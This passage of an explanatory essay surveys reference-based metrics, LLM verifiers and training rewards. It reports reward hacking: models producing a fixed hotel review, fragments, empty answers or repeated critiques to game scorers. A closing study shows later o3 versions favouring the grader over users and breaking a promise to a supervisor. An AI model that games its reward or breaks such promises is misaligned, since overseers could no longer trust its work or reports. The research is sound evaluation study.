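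Programmers can solve the same problem in many ways, so the model may have been taking marks off correct programs for differing from the solution. The totals can't confirm this because they don't show which programs lost marks. The effect also didn't recur on the machine learning exam, where removing the reference hardly changed the same model's accuracy.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more for many open-weight models. A short passage told the grader to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit to work that didn't run correctly. On the computer vision exam, it made 14 of 17 open-weight models so inaccurate that the researchers no longer counted them as usable graders, and three of those gave almost everyone zero. The reference solution was the same with or without the passage. On the other exam, the passage made seven of the models more accurate,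 because they had been marking too generously.

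## Translation and summary metrics based on reference texts

A short-answer grader usually looks for one idea, but a sentence can have many good translations. Translation researchers have still scored systems against reference translations since the early 2000s, because having people rate every new version is slow and expensive. They have also compared these scores with human ratings many times, so there is good evidence about when to trust the scores.

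### How BLEU works

BLEU dates from 2002. It compares a machine translation with one or more human translations of the same text. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of the translation's runs that also occur in a reference. These shares are p₁ to p₄. A run earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so repeating "the" doesn't help. The score is:

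BLEU = BP × exp(¼ × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄))

The second part is the geometric mean of the four shares. BP is a brevity penalty. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to match a reference. BP is 1 if the translation is longer than the reference closest to it in length. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the translation's length and r is that reference's length.

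Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, give an example with four reference translations. The machine translation is "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ...". Punctuation marks count as words.

| Length of run | Runs in the translation | Runs found in a reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
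| 2 words | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 words | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 words | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

The closest reference also has 18 words, so there is no penalty, and BLEU is (0.83 × 0.59 × 0.31 × 0.20)^¼, or about 0.42. Researchers usually add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the score, then multiply the score by 100.

ROUGE is the usual counterpart for summaries. It was designed to measure how much of the reference occurs in the output, whereas BLEU measures the reverse. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts adjacent pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest shared sequence.

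Learned metrics compare meaning as well as words. BLEURT is a version of the language model BERT trained further on human ratings of translations. It predicts the rating a person would give a translation by comparing it with a reference. COMET works similarly but also uses the original text. Both can give credit for a synonym even when no reference contains it, which BLEU can't do.

### What BLEU cannot distinguish

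In the example, 10 of the 17 word pairs match a reference. Cutting the sentence at the other seven pairs leaves eight pieces without breaking any matching run of words. These pieces can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways, and every version would score at least about as well as the original. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". "When" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" wouldn't change the score either.

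No translation system would produce most of these versions, and their number shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference. But Callison-Burch and colleagues also found the problem in real output. Two translations had similar numbers of matching runs, but two judges gave the first 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it conveyed, and the second 5 and 4. The first left out that an Iranian minister would boycott a conference. The second said that he would "not attend", which earned no credit because the reference said "boycott". BLEU gives every word the same weight, which is also why a false answer could outscore a correct rewording in the ice example.

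In a 2005 American government evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry people rated best came sixth out of seven by BLEU. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing between machine translations of phrases and editing the result. Among the other six entries, which were fully automatic and much alike, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the ratings for meaning. Including the human-assisted entry reduced that to 14%. BLEU also badly underrated Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, compared with systems that had learned from translated text.

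These systems are now outdated, but the results help explain when BLEU is useful. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended it for tracking changes to one system, comparing systems of the same type and tuning a system's settings. They advised against using it to compare systems that work in very different ways.

### Good translations that look unlike the reference

BLEU's treatment of Systran suggests that the metric can penalise good translations for being unusual. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) traced part of this problem to the references. Human translators often keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, which makes their translations less natural than ordinary writing in the target language. If the references are translated this way, BLEU will favour systems that translate literally.

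To test this, Freitag and colleagues took the German reference translations from a 2019 contest at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, and asked linguists to paraphrase them as much as possible without changing the meaning. The table shows the seven systems that people rated highest.

| Rank by human rating | Human rating | BLEU with the ordinary reference | BLEU with the paraphrased reference |
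|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 6 | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

BLEU ranked the best system sixth when it used the ordinary reference. Using the paraphrased reference, it ranked the systems in the same order as the human raters did, apart from two ties. Across all 22 systems, the paraphrased reference raised the rank correlation between BLEU and the human ratings from 0.72 to 0.79. On the previous year's contest, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

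The scores fell so far because the paraphrases shared much less wording with the translations. The remaining matches were more informative. With ordinary references, the four-word sequence that the best system matched most often was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

People rated the paraphrases as slightly less accurate than the translations they came from (81.8 versus 85.3 out of 100), so the most accurate reference isn't necessarily the best one to score against. Freitag and colleagues suspect the ratings are partly unfair, because a literal translation is easier to check against the original.

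Adding both paraphrases to the two ordinary references left BLEU's rank correlation unchanged at 0.75. Most of the word sequences that matched a paraphrase also matched an ordinary reference, so the paraphrases hardly changed the scores. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) found, however, that adding machine-written paraphrases sometimes moderately improved agreement with human judgments and rarely did harm.

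The evidence from Freitag and colleagues covers only English-to-German translation. It concerns the ranking of whole systems, so it doesn't show how often BLEU gives a low score to an individual good translation. But it does show that even a good reference translation can introduce bias.

### Training on the score

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, tested what happens when a model is trained to maximise ROUGE. They trained one version of a news summariser in the usual way, to predict the next word of human summaries, a second with ROUGE-L as a reward, and a third on both objectives. Five people rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

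| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE scores was by far the least readable. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended with phrases such as "In 11 races" and "And". It also claimed that "Button has out-qualified", which the article had said of Lewis Hamilton. That summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the other two versions' summaries of the same article scored 42 and 44.

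Training on both objectives fixed the readability problem while keeping some of the gain in ROUGE. Next-word prediction penalizes fragments because human summaries don't contain them. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) took a similar approach, combining ROUGE with a reward for summaries that follow logically from the reference. People preferred its summaries to those of an earlier model. That comparison doesn't show how much the second reward contributed, because the earlier model had not been trained on ROUGE either.

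Even a metric that compares meaning can be exploited. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems in the usual way, then trained them further to maximise one of several metrics. When they used BLEURT for English to German, the system began translating unrelated sentences as the same praise for a hotel's location and staff. Two versions of this review made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a sentence about sunshine.

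The system's average BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The hotel review scored well on BLEURT, as nonsense essays had on e-rater, but nobody had set out to write it. The system learned to produce it during training because it earned a high reward. Training on BARTScore, another metric built on a language model, produced a system that often repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

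Yan and colleagues think the system produced the hotel review because its training data contained many real ones, which made such sentences easy to produce. BLEURT's training data may have included similar text. A fixed sentence like this can't get a high BLEU score against every reference, because it would have to contain the words of each one. The summariser trained on ROUGE had to use words from each article, so its output at least stayed on the subject.

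Training on BLEURT caused no collapse when the systems translated into English, and training on COMET caused none in any of the six language directions. Training on COMET did lower BLEU scores, by 15% for English to German, but it raised scores from UniTE, another learned metric. This may mean that the translations kept the meaning but used different words. The higher UniTE scores are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because COMET and UniTE are built on the same language model and may share its flaws. Yan and colleagues compared metrics with one another, which can't detect a weakness they all share.

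The system stopped repeating the hotel review when BLEURT was combined with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. Adding ordinary word-by-word training, as with the summariser, also stopped the repetition. A trick that satisfies one objective is less likely to satisfy a second.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The best evidence on the other side comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which trained modern language models to score well on BLEU. The researchers first checked how well BLEU predicts which of two chatbot answers a person prefers. They used 889 comparisons by real users and had other language models write reference answers, since the comparisons came with none.

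| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Smaller reward model | 76.7% |
| Larger reward model | 77.6% |

A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to predict which answers people will like. BLEU with five references came close to both reward models. (The paper's introduction gives a different figure for the larger one, 75.6%.) Reference quality made a large difference. One reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet was enough for more than 72% agreement, but with references by the very small model, BLEU did worse than picking the longer answer.

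Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in training. This works like training with an answer-key verifier, except that BLEU scored the model's eight answers to each prompt, and most prompts were writing tasks with no single right answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with the smaller reward model and, separately, by direct imitation of the references. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following tests.

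| Model | Before this training | Imitating references | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models. BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly better on Llama, but it produced only about 60% of the reward model's gain on the smaller Qwen model. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the improvement from BLEU didn't come from extra training alone.

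GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, did the scoring in these tests, so the human ratings are an important check. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which training had produced which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%, with ties included in both figures. The second rater preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in the other 47.5% of cases, and may have preferred the BLEU-trained model's answer less often. The results suggest that the two methods are of similar quality, but 120 examples and two raters are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

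The BLEU-trained model showed little sign of gaming the metric. On an automatic measure of factual accuracy, it did better than the other two models on two sets of questions and about as well as the version trained with the reward model on a third. It scored 66.7 on creative tasks, against 67.2 for the reward-model version. It started 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contained the word, so copying the references can't have been the cause.

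BLEU agreed poorly with people's preferences on mathematics, where the same result can be written in quite different ways. Chang and colleagues also warn that BLEU may work badly across languages, and that they tested only a narrow range of model sizes.

### Why BLEU may have worked this time

Chang and colleagues credit better references, stronger starting models and better training methods. The 2017 summariser had learned to write almost entirely from news articles and their summaries. The models in *BLEUBERI* had already learned from vast amounts of text, so they were unlikely to produce fragments. An answer made of fragments would also match few four-word runs in a reference.

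The evidence that reference quality matters is good when BLEU is only used to choose between answers, but weaker when it is used for training. References that agreed better with users' preferences tended to produce better models, but the correlation was only 0.34. The task may also matter, because many of the prompts asked for a particular format or particular facts. A good reference contains both, so copying its wording can bring real improvements.

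Training was also short, a single pass through 5,000 prompts. The translation system that learned the hotel review reached its highest BLEURT score after 5,750 steps, while the systems translating into English peaked within 550 steps and did not collapse. Long training may have led the first system to the flaw, but the flaw may also be why its score kept rising for so long. Steps in the two studies are also not comparable.

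Chang and colleagues compared different references and rewards on the same model, but they acknowledge they did not fully explore the effect of training time. A useful experiment would be to keep training a model on BLEU well past the point where they stopped and have people rate its answers at regular intervals. If BLEU kept rising while the ratings fell, the short training would be at least part of the explanation.

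### Metric interference

A metric can mislead even when a system's outputs aren't obviously wrong. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it "metric interference" when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it.

A common way to improve a system is to have it produce several translations and use a metric to pick one. Pombal and colleagues did this from English to Chinese, with 20 candidates for each sentence.

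| How the system chose its translation | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, no metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

Each learned metric gave its highest score to the translations it had chosen, while the other learned metric's score for them fell slightly. BLEU fell sharply, but the translations didn't necessarily get worse. Earlier studies found that people tend to prefer translations chosen this way, and BLEU may just be penalising different wording. But the rise in COMET no longer shows how much the translations improved.

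At WMT in 2024, a system that used COMET to choose its translations came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. The organisers had used metrics other than COMET for the automatic ranking, but this didn't prevent the mismatch. Learned metrics often share training data and design, and Pombal and colleagues found that choosing translations by BLEURT also distorted COMET scores.

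Interference was milder when developers used a metric only to select training data. Systems still scored best on the metric used to select their data, but on most metrics they also outscored a system trained on a random sample.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses other metrics' scores to predict what COMET would have given a translation without interference. The improvement was small. On the 2024 data, corrected COMET's agreement with human rankings was 0.8278, against 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET, and among the best systems it was 0.685 against 0.678.

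Researchers now take some precautions. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one metric to choose translations and five others to evaluate them, and added human ratings for English to Japanese. Some of the five are learned metrics that may share the first one's biases, so BLEU and the human ratings are more independent checks. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that automatic scores may favour systems that use a metric to choose their output. The organisers of WMT's 2025 translation contest based the official ranking on human evaluation.

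### How well current metrics agree with people

WMT also tests the metrics themselves. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares dozens of them with human ratings. The table gives averages for 14 language pairs. The second column shows how well each metric's scores agreed with human ratings of different translations of the same passage. The other two show how well the scores identified the better of two systems, and the last column leaves out systems whose developers may have tuned them on metrics.

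| Metric | Single passages | Whole systems | Whole systems, without those possibly tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (compares embeddings) | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF (counts shared runs of letters) | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.543 | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4.1, with no reference | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

The simple reference-based metrics did surprisingly well in 2025, although learned metrics had usually beaten them in earlier years. The organisers could not fully explain the change. The 2025 texts were longer and harder and covered more languages, some of which the learned metrics may not have been trained on.

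Metric interference, which occurs when systems are tuned on the metrics used to evaluate them, explains part of it. When systems that may have been tuned this way were excluded, COMET's agreement with human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU's. BLEU's figure hardly changed, probably because few developers still optimise for it. A crude metric can therefore become more useful once developers stop tuning systems on it. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

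References still added information. TASER, a metric that uses OpenAI's o3 model, agreed with people more when given a reference, with agreement rising from 0.499 to 0.549 on single passages and from 0.833 to 0.846 on whole systems. But a poor reference can make a metric less reliable. In three language pairs, people rated the human reference below several machine translations. BLEU's agreement with people was 0.15 lower in those pairs than in the five where the reference was clearly the best translation, while several language models judging without a reference agreed with people more. The two groups involve different languages, so reference quality may not be the only cause.

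Metrics are still changing quickly. WMT (2026) put more emphasis on judging translations in context for the 2026 contest. The resulting paper, listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate, describes compact open models in its title as "Competitive Quality Evaluators".

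## Reference answers as a training reward for language models

One translation system trained with BLEURT as its reward began turning unrelated sentences into hotel reviews, but several chatbots became better at following instructions when trained with BLEU. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn from a simpler reward, usually on mathematics problems, where a verifier gives 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

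### From a verdict to a change in the model

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question, often eight. To calculate each answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

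Suppose three of eight answers are correct. If the verifier accepts all three, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If the verifier rejects one of the three because of its notation, that answer's advantage is −0.58, the same as for the five wrong answers, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct.

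The checker's random mistakes largely cancel out over many thousands of answers, but the model learns from mistakes that always affect the same kind of answer, which don't cancel out, just as it learns from correct verdicts.

The method also has limits unrelated to mistakes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that it needs questions with known answers, and that a single verdict at the end gives the model little information about which steps of its reasoning were sound.

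### Rules and language models as verifiers

A rule-based verifier uses hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on answers to problems from four mathematics training sets and one general science set. They compared the verifiers' results with GPT-4o's labels of which answers matched the reference. Those labels agreed closely with the judgments of two people on a sample of 1,000 (a kappa of 0.93). The table shows how many of a strong model's correct answers each verifier accepted.

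| Rule-based verifier | Mathematics (average of four sets) | General science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL, mostly string matching | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 93% | 47% |

These verifiers rarely accepted wrong answers; on mathematics, about 99% or more of the answers they accepted were correct. Their weakness was rejecting correct answers that were written differently from the reference. One gave an angle as 45° when the reference was π/4, and another wrote out in full a formula that the reference gave in shorthand.

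The average acceptance rate of 86% that Huang and colleagues give in their introduction is for the crudest of the three verifiers. The other two rejected only 7% or 8% of correct answers in mathematics. The science results are much worse, probably because the answers come in more varied forms.

The verifier rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve harder problems, whose answers its rules often misjudge. The verifier is therefore least reliable on the problems a strong model can learn the most from.

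Some developers check their verifiers before training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes ruling out two verifiers after examining a sample of problems by hand. It warns that the verifier chosen instead, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, can still misjudge unusual formats and problems with several answers.

A model-based verifier is a language model, so it can work out that 45° equals π/4 without a rule for converting angles. Huang and colleagues gave several such models the answers that the Hugging Face verifier had rejected, some of which were correct. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters accepted 59% of the correct answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. General-verifier, a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task, accepted 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

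These results suggest a hybrid in which a language model rechecks the answers that the rules reject. In tests on mathematics, the hybrid raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points over the rules alone, and about 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

### How a worse method can earn more

False rejections do the most harm when they fall mainly on one way of solving a problem. In an invented example, a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers in the usual form, 60% of correct answers in an unusual form, and 3% of wrong answers. The model can use either of two methods, one that produces answers in the usual form and one that produces them in the unusual form.

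| | Usual method | Unusual method |
|---|---|---|
| How often the method is right | 70% | 80% |
| Reward from correct answers | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.480 |
| Reward from wrong answers | 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.009 | 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.006 |
| Average reward | 0.674 | 0.486 |

Training favours the usual method, although that method is wrong more often than the unusual one. Even if the unusual method were always right, its average reward would be only 0.60. At 80% accuracy, its reward would exceed the usual method's only if the verifier accepted at least 84% of its correct answers.

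The verifier's overall acceptance rate can hide this problem. If one correct answer in ten has the unusual form, the verifier accepts 91.5% of all correct answers, which is close to the rate the better rule-based verifiers achieved on mathematics.

But a model can often change the form of its answer without changing its method. If it finds an angle by an unusual route, it can still convert the result to π/4 at the end, and training rewards it for doing so. The model loses some useful training and learns the expected notation, which is fairly harmless. The danger is greater when the method determines the form of the answer, as it often does in explanations.

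### What better verifiers add

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using different verifiers. The first two rows of the table show average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The last row shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training questions | Before training | Rules only | Hybrid with an existing model | Hybrid with the researchers' own fine-tuned verifier |
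|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The clearest result is that training with only rules and an answer key raised the mathematics score by 14 to 18 points, even though reference matching wrongly rejected some correct answers.

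The hybrid with an existing model added another two to four points. On DeepScaleR, extra training with rules alone did not close the gap. The science result is less certain because GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a 3.6-point gap is about seven questions.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compares the two kinds of verifier in training, and finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check. The choice of verifier should matter less for DeepScaleR, which contains many numerical answers from competitions. A developer whose answers are mostly numbers may therefore gain little from adding a model-based verifier, which increased training time by about a quarter in Huang and colleagues' hybrid.

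### Verifiers that fail during training

The last column of the table shows that a verifier can improve on a fixed test set and still do poorly when used in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier on examples with known verdicts. On the test set, the share of correct answers it rescued rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. In training, however, it was the worst of the model-based verifiers.

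The researchers detected the problem by having GPT-4o judge a sample of the model's answers at regular intervals. On DeepScaleR, the verifier's rewards matched GPT-4o's judgments for about 450 steps. Then the rewards rose sharply while the model's real accuracy fell. The model had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted. The same thing happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science questions, where the model ended up slightly worse than it had started.

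In a wider test, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many language-model verifiers accepted answers with no content, even when given the reference answer. Verifiers retrained on examples of such answers almost never accepted them.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier can accept an empty answer, even when given the correct one, partly because superficial features of the answer can steer the reasoning it writes before its verdict. The verifier might also solve the problem itself and then credit the model with the solution, much as GPT-4 seemed to do on the medical exam.

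A verifier called xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and nearly all of the researchers' attempts to trick it failed. When they used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout, and the model did as well on a set of competition problems as with any other verifier. This was a single run, but it makes verifiers that don't write out their reasoning look like the better choice for training.

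A verifier can be vulnerable to gaming even if no gaming appears during training. The small general-purpose verifier behind the 57.3 on DeepScaleR caused no problems in training, yet it accepted more than 20% of the wrong answers that used certain tricks. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover those tricks. If so, a verifier that worked well for one model could fail with a stronger one.

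Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how a verifier will perform during training, just as agreement on ordinary essays was to e-rater's behaviour in the 2001 challenge. The answers in the test set came from models that had not trained against the verifier. Training changes which answers the verifier receives, favouring those it wrongly accepts. Liu, Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reward models in general and recommend testing them as developers will use them.

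### Keywords as a reward for open-ended writing

Exact answers are not available for most writing tasks. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tried to get a more reliable signal from reference texts than BLEU provides. A language model lists the key points of each reference and picks out keywords for each point, which together make up about 15% of the text. The program then finds the same keywords in the new answer and compares the two sequences:

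score for a key point = length of the longest keyword sequence common to both ÷ length of the longer keyword sequence

The content reward is the average score over all key points. If there are several references, the program takes the best score for each point. A second reward comes from short programs that check whether the answer shares measurable features of the reference's style, such as its length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the two.

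The content reward does better than BLEU on the ice question, with "ice", "less dense" and "water" as the keywords. The correct rewording, "Ice is less dense than water, so it floats", scores 1.00. The false answer with "more dense" scores 0.67 because one keyword is missing, and the scrambled answer scores 0.33 because its keywords are in the wrong order. The answer about molecules still scores nothing unless a reference makes the same point. The false answer "Ice is not less dense than water" also scores 1.00, because it contains all the keywords in the right order.

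This combination of topic words and countable features of form resembles e-rater, but it worked well as a training reward. The table shows average scores on five instruction-following tests.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| BLEU as the reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
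| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style as the reward | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The keyword reward outperformed both the reward model and the larger imitation run, and it used a tenth as many prompts as the imitation run. It used three references for each prompt, which worked better than one.

BLEU did much worse in Jiang and colleagues' study than in *BLEUBERI*, where it usually beat imitation. The two studies used different prompts, references and tests, so it is hard to say why. Jiang and colleagues were also comparing their own method with a rival's, and developers usually put more effort into their own.

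A list of keywords in the right order would earn the full content reward, and text of the right length and format would earn much of the rest. The models don't seem to have learned to exploit this, since their scores on independent tests rose. But they trained on only 10,000 prompts, and the translation system that learned the hotel review needed thousands of steps.

### Rewarding a critic for recall

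In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a case in which training did exploit a comparison with reference texts. They were training a critic, a language model that reads two answers to a question, criticises both and says which is better. The usual reward depends only on the choice, and with two options a critic can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Even strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed criticisms in about a quarter of the cases where they chose correctly.

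The researchers therefore also rewarded the critic for making the same criticisms as a human expert. At first they measured recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. On 49 hand-labelled examples, a version of recall was the most accurate way to tell good critiques from bad, at 94%.

Recall failed as a reward because it does not penalize extra points. If the human made two points and the critic makes 20 that include both, recall is 1.00, although only 10% of the critic's points match. The critic learned to write far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results fell while its reward rose.

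Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also depends on the share of the critic's points that match. In this example, F1 is only 0.18. The new reward worked for longer, but late in training the critic began to repeat identical criticisms, and its choices got worse as its reward for criticism rose. The researchers then instructed the language model measuring similarity to check for repetition first. ETS had added a similar filter to e-rater after the 2001 challenge.

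The human critiques still helped. A critic trained with them averaged 0.634 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.616 for one trained only on its choices. (The paper gives the first average as 0.648, which doesn't match the seven scores.) When the researchers used each critic to train a chatbot, language-model judges preferred the chatbot from the critic trained with human critiques in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so length can't explain the preference.

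Part of the success came from combining two rewards. The critic received no reward for its criticisms if it chose the wrong answer, and removing this condition lowered the average to 0.628.

### A reference as a standard to beat

A reference can also make a reward harder to game. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot for emotional support, a task with no single right answer. One of their reward models, WorldPM, normally scores each reply on its own. A second version instead estimated the probability that the reply was better than a fixed, good reply to the same message.

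Without the reference, gaming began after about 3,000 training samples. The chatbot's replies kept getting longer regardless of their quality, because the good replies in WorldPM's training data had usually been longer than the bad ones. With the reference, the same problem began after about 4,000 samples and developed more gradually.

This is modest evidence for using references. The difference between 3,000 and 4,000 samples could partly be chance if each figure comes from one run. Replies were also rewarded for beating the reference, so a reply could earn a high reward without resembling it. That avoids penalising unusual replies, but WorldPM still scores quality, and its bias towards long replies was the original problem.

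Replacing WorldPM helped more than adding a reference. Its replacement, a reward model that reasoned in words before comparing each reply with the reference, showed no sudden rise in reward, although the researchers used it together with a second reward for sounding human. This is another case in which the more accurate judge was easier to exploit, since WorldPM had scored 98% on a fixed test set and its replacement 93%.

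### Training compared with exam coaching

The chatbot's long replies and the critic's repeated points resemble what coached candidates do, but a model in training learns these habits directly from the reward. A candidate sits an exam a few times and learns about the scorer mainly from teachers, who pass on what seems to have worked for others. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, the verifier scored eight answers to each of 1,024 questions at every step, so it had judged about 3.7 million answers by the time the gaming became obvious.

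The closest educational case is State the Essence, the program that let pupils revise a summary and get a new score as often as they liked. Those pupils also found easy ways to raise the score without anyone teaching them. But they knew what they were doing and could stop, whereas a model in training can pick up a trick by accident.

A developer can save the model at every stage of training, have an independent judge mark its answers, and go back to an earlier version if the reward and the judge's marks diverge. This works only if the judge does not share the verifier's weaknesses. Exam boards lack this advantage. ETS could only infer coaching from unusual patterns in the scores of people it had never observed studying.

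### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

A candidate can memorise a template without knowing why it works, or can study what examiners want and adapt to each exam. A model could likewise learn a fixed habit that happens to score well, or learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. If the grader's criteria change, only the second kind of model will adjust its answers.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for the second possibility, which they call reward-seeking. They came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one experiment, one copy's documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred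 single ones. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If the two copies then wrote code differently, the difference showed whether the grader's or the users' preference had more influence on the model's code.

The documents had to describe the grader and users as having opposing preferences. If they mentioned only the grader, a model that wanted to help users might assume that users shared the grader's preference. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no such description to imitate.

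The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leaders or the law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

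In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
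|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise in nearly 87% of cases before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated the broken promises. This improvement is not entirely reassuring, because the model became honest when its documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

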